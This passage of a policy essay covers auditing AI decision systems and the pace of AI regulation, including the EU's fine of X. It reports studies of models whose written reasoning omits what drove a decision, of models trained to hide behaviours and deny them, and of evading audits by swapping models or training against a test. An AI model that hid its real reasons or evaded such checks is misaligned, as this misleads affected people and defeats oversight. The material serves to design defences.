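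*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions closer to those that disclosure laws cover. The researchers asked seven models to screen job candidates, loan applications and university applicants. Another AI model suggested details that might affect the decisions, and the researchers submitted each application in two versions that differed only in one such detail. They then checked whether the decision changed and whether the screening model's reasoning cited the detail.

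In the loan test, adding one sentence that identified the applicant with a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, the refusal treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while the approval treated it as outweighed by good credit, so a refused applicant would have received a plausible letter about debt. The models date from 2025, so current rates may differ, but an inspector can run the same kind of test on any model that accepts queries. The test doesn't require anyone to decide which applicants deserved a loan, so it avoids the weeks of expert reading in the CandidateRank example.

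Newer models still leave things out of their reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or through a tool, such as an email search. They counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. All 15 models recorded it less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. An AI hiring agent that came across a candidate's politics online might therefore act on them without mentioning them in its reasoning.

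When the law requires a decision to be explained, a model's written reasoning is useful mainly if it points to wrongdoing. Reasoning that cites an applicant's religion gives the inspector good grounds to investigate, but religion may have influenced the decision even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. A lender that copies the reasoning into a refusal letter should therefore have to show by testing that the reasons are true.

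### Passing the audit with a different model

A company could pass an audit with a fair model and then use another one on customers. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much discrimination it could add while giving the same answers in every case the auditor had checked. When the two groups are the same size, the maximum increase in the gap between their acceptance rates is:

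(N − B) / s

N is the number of decisions that the company could change to widen the gap, B is the number of cases the auditor can check, and s is the size of each group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the audited model accepts 300 of each. The company could widen the gap by accepting the 700 refused men and refusing the 300 accepted women, so N is 1,000. If the auditor checks 400 cases, the maximum increase is:

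(1,000 − 400) / 1,000 = 0.60

The company could therefore favour men by 60 percentage points, and all 400 answers would still match. This is a worst case, because it assumes the company knows which cases the auditor checked and can choose its new model's answer to each application. In experiments with ordinary models, Verma and colleagues found less room for manipulation. A 60-point gap would also be obvious to anyone who counted the decisions afterwards, so auditors should repeat the count once the system is in use.

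Auditors can make cheating harder by using their own data. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses how auditors can notice when a company's answers look suspiciously fair, if they already have some idea of how a plausible model would answer.

Some sellers of access to language models appear to substitute one model for another. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested three unofficial resellers that claimed to offer well-known models. Of 24 connections, 11 failed a test that identifies a model by its characteristic responses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% of medical exam questions right through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The identification test is probabilistic, and a technical fault could also lower accuracy. But a clinic that bought access this way could honestly describe the official model in its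 documents while its patients got something much worse.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so their behaviour in ordinary use is better evidence.

### Linking decisions to the inspected model

The simplest remedy is surprise sampling. An inspector picks recent decisions at random, without warning, and reruns them on the model that the company filed. Suppose the company secretly used another model and 5% of its decisions differ from those the filed model would have made. The chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one of these is:

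1 − 0.95^60 = 0.954, or about 95%

To catch a difference in 1% of decisions with the same confidence, the inspector would need about 300 randomly chosen queries. Verma and colleagues cite a proof that, if the model is sufficiently flexible, no other way of choosing black-box queries does better than random selection.

If an inspector can only query a service over the internet, the questions should look like ordinary use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that sends natural questions, each only once, so the company has little chance of recognising the inspector. However, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software method that reliably catches a determined provider. It describes secure hardware as the most robust solution, in which a part of the processor sealed off from the company certifies which program and model it has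 loaded.

Surprise sampling depends on honest logs, but a company could rewrite its logs before the inspector arrives. The regulator could require the company to send it a digital fingerprint of the model and of each day's log before any inspection. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different code, and the code reveals nothing about the file's contents. If the inspector later asks for the log of 3 March, the company has to produce the file that matches the code from that day. This costs the company almost nothing, but it does not show that the log was true when the company wrote it.

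A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a system in which the company first publishes a fingerprint of its model. The auditor supplies an input and receives the output with a proof, which a computer checks against the fingerprint. The company's parameters stay secret, which would remove one of its main objections to inspection.

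The main obstacle is computing time. Wang projects that proving one run of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, would take about 14 minutes, or about two minutes with 12 graphics processors. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that an earlier system took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters and about 15 minutes for one with 13 billion. If each proof took 15 minutes, a lender that decides 1,000 applications a day would need 250 hours of computing to prove all of a day's decisions, or five hours to prove a random sample of 20. Frontier models are much larger, so full proofs are still impractical for them.

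Anchuri and colleagues reduce the time to milliseconds by checking only part of the calculation. The company commits to all the intermediate values, and the auditor then picks a random path through them from the output back to the input. The company reveals the values along that path, and the auditor checks them against the promised model. This catches a model that behaves very differently from the promised one, but it may miss a subtle change. It also reveals some information about the model.

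No such proof shows that the model is fair, that the lender entered the applicant's true income, or that the lender followed the model's answer. For a lender or employer, rerunning the model on a surprise sample of cases would usually be cheaper and need less new technology. Proofs would be most useful where the company has a good reason not to give the inspector a copy of the model.

### Updates, suppliers and agents

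Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change models, the software around them changes and people use them differently. CandidateRank's developer retrains it every three months. If one expert needs seven weeks to read the CVs, the audit will describe a version due to be replaced six weeks later.

The inspector can avoid repeating most of that work by keeping the labelled CVs and running them through each new version, which might take minutes. The CVs must stay secret, or the developer could train the program to do well on them. Secrecy is hard to ensure if the program runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can record everything the inspector enters. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) adds that the sample must contain a minimum number of people from each group, because a model's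 owner could otherwise change the proportions between groups.

Systems with parts from several suppliers pose a different problem, because, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes, nobody sees the whole system. Suppose CandidateRank runs on another company's language model and starts scoring candidates with foreign degrees lower. The employer has the hiring decisions, CandidateRank's developer has its instructions to the language model, and that model's maker knows whether it released an update that week. An inspector who asks only the employer may learn nothing useful. If every log entry had to record the exact version of each component, the inspector could see whom to ask next. Suppliers would have to give each update a version number and tell their customers about it, as the better ones already do.

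Using an agent makes a decision harder to reproduce. If a hiring agent searches the web for each candidate, its recommendation may depend on a page that has since changed, so rerunning the same model could give a different answer. The log therefore has to include what each tool returned as well as what the agent asked for. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* lists records of tool use among the evidence that a company deploying someone else's model normally has. Keeping these records means storing more personal data about candidates, so the law should also limit how long companies hold them and who can read them.

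### Should inspectors look inside the model at all?

Some people think inspectors should concentrate on what a system does and how its developer works, and spend little time on the model's internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives this view some support. The researchers trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then had ten guesses at each model's hidden behaviour.

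With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best black-box tool, which used another AI model to write varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools helped with some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group, but one tool meant to make models more honest cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. A regulator with a small budget would therefore do better to learn to ask good questions before buying tools to examine a model's internals. But the best tool still failed in more than 40% of attempts, and better white-box tools may change the ranking.

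For hiring and lending systems, testing outcomes is usually the best place to start, because these systems make thousands of decisions that an inspector can count, and discrimination law often depends on those results. The AI Act lets national authorities see source code only as a last resort, so this restriction hinders them less than it might seem, provided they can run the program and obtain past decisions.

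Outcomes are a poor way to judge the risk of rare disasters, because an inspector can't wait for a frontier model to help with several attacks and then compare the rates. Tests before release can measure dangerous abilities, but they may miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. Access to a model's internals is useful, even though the tools for studying them are immature, because it is one of the few sources of evidence that do not depend on provoking the behaviour first.

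The developer's procedures matter for both kinds of system. Brundage and colleagues argue that tests of a single model can miss risks from poor security, weak management or models that a company uses only internally. An inspector can also use records and interviews to check things that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether staff spent 200 hours testing the safeguards, as the company had promised. But a company can follow every procedure and still sell a biased program, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

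One proposal for auditing frontier developers defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, recommended as a near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more non-public information and makes them less dependent on the company's word. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels were considered not yet feasible in January 2026. Until the fourth level is feasible, a law that relies on audits also needs protected whistleblowers and heavy penalties for false answers.

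## A fine that took two years, and how fast institutions move

Even when an inspector can prove a breach, the penalty may be years away. The European Commission had not fined any maker of a general-purpose model by early December 2026, so the best guide to its speed is a case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social media platform, €120 million under that law. Christoph calls the DSA the closest precedent for the AI Office's powers. The Commission enforces both the DSA and the AI Act itself, through much the same steps.

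### What X failed to disclose

The DSA's heaviest duties cover platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and they applied to X from 28 August 2023. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found that X had breached three of these duties since that date.

| Duty | What X did | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Not to deceive users through the design of the site (Article 25) | Sold the blue "verified" checkmark to anyone who paid, which misled users about which accounts were authentic | €45 million |
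| To keep a public archive of advertisements (Article 39) | Offered an archive that people could not search properly or rely on, with no working connection for automated queries | €35 million |
| To give qualified researchers access to public data (Article 40) | Charged fees, read the eligibility rules narrowly, capped the amount of data and banned automated copying | €40 million |

X argued that users knew what the checkmark now meant and that the Commission had given companies too little guidance. The Commission rejected both arguments, though it counted the law's novelty in X's favour when it set the fine.

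These breaches were much easier to prove than a test missing from a technical file, because anyone could buy a checkmark or try to search the archive. The case still took almost two years, even though the Commission called the infringements "self-explanatory" and relied mainly on evidence it had gathered itself, partly by testing the site.

### From opening the case to the fine

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
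| 18 December 2023 | The Commission opens formal proceedings |
| 22 December 2023 – 3 July 2024 | It sends four requests for information, having sent one in October, and holds four meetings with X. X answers in stages. |
| 12 July 2024 | It adopts preliminary findings against X and Musk |
| 1 August 2024 | It gives X the documents it cited |
| 5–9 August 2024 | X's outside advisers read the rest of the file |
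| 26 September 2024 | X replies, after two extensions |
| 25–27 February 2025 | X asks for feedback. The Commission answers that it is still investigating. |
| 28 March 2025 | X and xAI come under one parent company |
| 2–20 June 2025 | The Commission asks about the new structure, and X answers |
| 5 December 2025 | The Commission adopts the decision and the fine |

The case lasted 718 days. The Commission spent 207 of them reaching its preliminary findings, X had 76 to read the file and reply, and the Commission took the remaining 435 to decide.

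The steps that most directly protect the company fall within these 76 days. The company learns from the preliminary findings what it has to answer, can search the file for evidence in its favour, and can contest the case in writing before anyone punishes it. X first had until 9 August to reply, so the extensions added 48 days, or about 7% of the total. Removing them would have saved little time and given X a better argument on appeal.

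X says even this was not enough. Its advisers had five working days in a room at the Commission with about 3,800 documents and four laptops, two of which crashed. They could not take the documents away or discuss them outside. The Commission replied that its technicians had arrived within two minutes, that the advisers never asked for more time, and that only five documents had redactions. But it admitted handing over one document late by mistake, and it added about 15 to the file after the advisers noticed they were missing. Brandstätter and Hirst (2026), in *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on ‘rigid’ evidence rules*, expect EU judges to examine these restrictions.

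The 435 days after X's reply are harder to explain. The Irish Times' *Brussels stalls probe into Elon Musk's X amid US trade talks* (2025) cites three officials who said that a decision would probably follow once the trade negotiations became clearer. *EU's X investigation under DSA delayed by procedures, not politics* (Newman, 2025) attributes the delay to procedure instead, and the Commission has said it wanted to get the case legally and technically right, according to The Irish Times' *EU fines Elon Musk's X €120m for transparency violations* (2025). Both explanations may be partly true, but probably neither accounts for the whole delay. X's change of ownership required new questions, but X answered them within three weeks. The EU and the US announced a trade deal in late July, more than four months before the fine.

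### What the fine has changed

The DSA caps each fine at 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Analysts forecast revenue of about €2 billion for X in 2025, which would put the cap at €120 million for each breach, or €360 million for all three. The Commission argued that the cap should be based on the combined turnover of every company Musk controls, and asked for that figure. X supplied only the turnover of its own holding company, and the Commission set the fine without the other companies' figures.

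X, its parent company and Musk filed three separate cases at the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. In a statement that Bitdefender quotes, X alleged "grave procedural errors" and "prosecutorial bias". The US Justice Department applied in September to support X, and the Commission answered that it had "a solid case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X could postpone payment by providing a bank guarantee, but the appeal does not suspend its duty to comply.

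If X misses a deadline under that duty, the Commission can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for every day of delay. For a company with annual revenue of €2 billion, this is up to about €274,000 a day. X met its deadline of 60 working days to propose changes to the checkmark, according to heise online's *X concedes on initial EU demands*. The Austrian credit agency faced no comparable daily charge and told CK nothing more for years after losing in court. One platform's behaviour is thin evidence, but it fits the view that companies respond to penalties that grow with delay.

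The other two breaches will take longer to fix. X promised a better search tool for its advertisements, free data for eligible researchers and faster screening of their applications. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, judged the plan insufficient in June 2026, mainly because of how X proposed to have it audited. The European Commission accepted the plan a month later after clarifying several points, according to its *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

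Researchers entitled to the data since August 2023 may therefore wait more than 40 months, until January 2027, to get it. Anyone who wanted to study posts on X before the European Parliament election of June 2024 has lost the chance.

The public also had to wait to read the decision. A committee of the US House of Representatives released a copy in January 2026, and the Commission didn't publish its own until May (MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026)). Tech Policy Press notes that the Commission normally keeps its requests for information and its evidence confidential. If the Commission had published the decision promptly, other platforms could have used the reasoning five months earlier to correct their own archives.

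The Commission has not yet settled a harder part of the case it opened in December 2023, on illegal content and the way X recommends posts. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission extended that part in early 2026 and began examining Grok, the AI tool built into X. One question is whether X assessed the risks before it added Grok's features. Answering it requires evidence of what X knew and when, which nobody can get by using the site.

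### Why law might always come too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early days of the car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

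Both halves of the dilemma affected the EU's AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no separate duties for general-purpose models, which few people outside the industry then used. Legislators added such duties while the bill was pending. They also exempted most hiring software sold before the rules for it take effect. They knew what could go wrong with that software, but applying the rules to every existing product would have been costly.

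Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can correct later, and disclosure duties fit this advice better than most rules. A legislature can drop a reporting requirement without anyone having to redesign a product, and the reports supply some of the knowledge that is missing early on. But a report cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, so for some risks early knowledge is useful only if an authority can also act on it.

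Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described a different difficulty, the "pacing problem", in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). He argues that laws are often written as if technology stood still, while legislatures, agencies and courts are becoming slower to revise them. Faster procedures would help with this but would do much less for Collingridge's dilemma, because a parliament that could pass a law overnight would still not know which harms to prevent.

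### How long the laws took

The pacing problem can be measured, at least roughly. METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI's "time horizon" doubles about every 3.6 months. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The number of doublings in a period is:

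doublings = months / 3.6

The table gives rounded months, with doublings in brackets. Adoption means final approval of the law. The first enforcement act is a formal demand for information, an inspection or an investigation.

| Law | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to application | Application to first enforcement act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, for X | 22 (6.1) | 10 (2.8) | 1.5 (0.4), request for information |
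| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 38 (10.6) | 14 (3.9) | 13 (3.6), requests for information |
| EU AI Act, hiring, credit and other listed uses | 38 (10.6) | 42 (11.7) | Duties begin in December 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 7 (1.9) | 13 (3.6) | None; penalties suspended |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | 21 (5.8) | 19 (5.3) | At most 24 (6.7), checks on 32 companies |
| Colorado's 2024 law and its replacement | 1 (0.3) | 31 (8.6) | Duties begin in January 2027 |
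| California's SB 53 | 9 (2.5) | 3 (0.8) | More than 6 (1.7), investigation |
| New York State's RAISE Act | 9 (2.5) | 12 (3.3) | Duties begin in January 2027 |

South Korea's count starts with the parliament elected in 2024, because earlier bills had lapsed. New York City's law counts as applying from July 2023, when the city began enforcing it.

At METR's rate, the length of task that AI models can complete would have grown from one hour when the Commission proposed the AI Act to about 1,500 hours by its adoption, or roughly nine months of full-time work. Over the 718 days of the X case, it would have doubled 6.6 times, a 94-fold increase.

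### What the doublings leave out

Those two figures assume today's pace, not the pace at the time. In METR's original data, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it would have grown about tenfold during the X case and about 43-fold while the AI Act was a bill. Legislators were still much slower than the technology, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the rate used.

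The measurements are uncertain, particularly for long tasks. As of its January update, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. The upper limit for one recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times the central estimate, a difference of more than four months of progress at the current rate. METR also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

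Some laws stay current even as the time horizon of AI systems grows. METR mostly tests software work, which gives a legislator little evidence about whether a bank gives honest reasons for refusing a loan. SyRI flagged Dutch benefit claimants with a points system, and X misled its users with a blue checkmark, neither of which depended on advanced AI. A duty to tell applicants that software scored them would work equally well after the time horizon had doubled ten times. Rules with a technical limit age much faster, as the thresholds for training computation have.

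The table also doesn't measure how good the laws were. Colorado's legislators passed their law in about five weeks and replaced it two years later. The AI Act took long enough to pass that legislators had time to notice general-purpose models. If they had finished in 2022, they might have had to start again.

### When institutions have been quick

SB 53 began to apply to companies about three months after Governor Newsom signed it. Developers could comply that fast partly because the largest already published safety frameworks. The three months also leave out the time spent legislating, since almost 23 months passed between the introduction of the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 and the day SB 53 began to apply.

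The AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after it gained its powers, and the Commission sent X a formal request about six weeks after the DSA's duties began. Officials had prepared in both cases. Legislators set the year's delay for general-purpose models, though they could have let the AI Office demand documents from August 2025 and delayed only the fines.

EU institutions took only about eight months to postpone the high-risk rules that companies and authorities were not ready for. How fast institutions move seems to depend heavily on whether they face a fixed date and whether the people who must act want the same thing.

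### Ways to act faster

The X case suggests setting a deadline for the Commission's decision, counted from the company's reply. This modest reform would leave the company's rights intact. EU merger control already has deadlines of 25 working days for a first review and normally 90 for an in-depth one. A six-month limit would have produced a decision on X by 26 March 2025, more than eight months before the actual decision and two days before X changed ownership. The Commission might drop difficult charges to finish on time, so it would need to be able to extend the deadline, and it would have to explain publicly why it had done so.

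Most other tools for speed move decisions away from elected legislators.

Delegated rulemaking lets an agency update the details of a law. The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations this way, and Parliament and the member states then normally have three months to object. A new law would take far longer. But choosing which companies have to comply is a political decision, and elected representatives can only accept or reject the Commission's threshold, not amend it. Legislators can limit this loss of control by delegating numbers and definitions while keeping the duties in the statute. In SB 53, California's legislators refused to delegate even the numbers and definitions.

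Codes of practice are quicker than legislation because no parliament has to pass them. Independent experts drafted the EU's code for general-purpose models in about nine months, from autumn 2024 to July 2025. The companies it was meant for took part in the discussions and could still decline to sign it. No elected representative voted on the text. A code is easiest to defend where it explains how to meet a duty that a legislature has already imposed, and it is a poor way to decide how much risk the public should bear.

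Interim measures allow an authority to act before it has finished its case. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, partly because the company had not told them how it used their data. OpenAI restored ChatGPT there on 28 April, after publishing more information and giving people a way to object. The authority took four weeks to get the kind of improvement that took the Commission years with X. However, a few officials had cut off everyone in the country on preliminary evidence, without the approval of any elected body. The AI Office's power to keep a model off the market carries the same danger. An automatic expiry date and quick access to a judge would limit that danger. In X's case, a narrower order could have given researchers access to the data before the 2024 election while the rest of the case continued.

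With a standing expert body, an authority doesn't have to spend weeks finding specialists after an incident. A US Senate bill by Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a safety board for AI. Schatz wants Congress to set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). A permanent board could also follow a problem across several companies, whereas the three researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack had six days at one company.

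How much such a board would weaken democratic control depends on its powers. If it only investigates and publishes advice, elected officials remain responsible for acting on it, but if it can stop a release, people whom voters did not choose and cannot remove decide which products a whole country may use. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would give the federal government the power to stop releases and would override state AI laws. The draft would therefore take decisions from state legislatures and concentrate them in Washington. Fixed terms, published reasons and a right of appeal would help, but the choice of members would matter at least as much because many specialists have ties to the industry.

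Duties triggered by measured capability need no further vote once they are in the statute. OpenAI's own framework already works like this for cybersecurity risk. A legislature could, for instance, require an outside audit of any model whose time horizon exceeds 100 hours. METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, so at the current rate the duty would start to apply after:

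3.6 × log₂(100 / 27) = 6.8 months

At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would take about 13 months. Legislators would not have to guess which forecast was right, because the duty would begin when the capability arrived. But whoever designs and runs the test would largely decide when the law applied, and METR is a private organisation. A model measured at 50 hours might really be above 100 if the margin of error were as wide as it was in January. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the test. The legislature could have a public agency run the test and require the audit whenever the upper limit of the estimate passed 100 hours. Some developers would then pay for an audit too early, but that would give them a reason to help improve the measurement.
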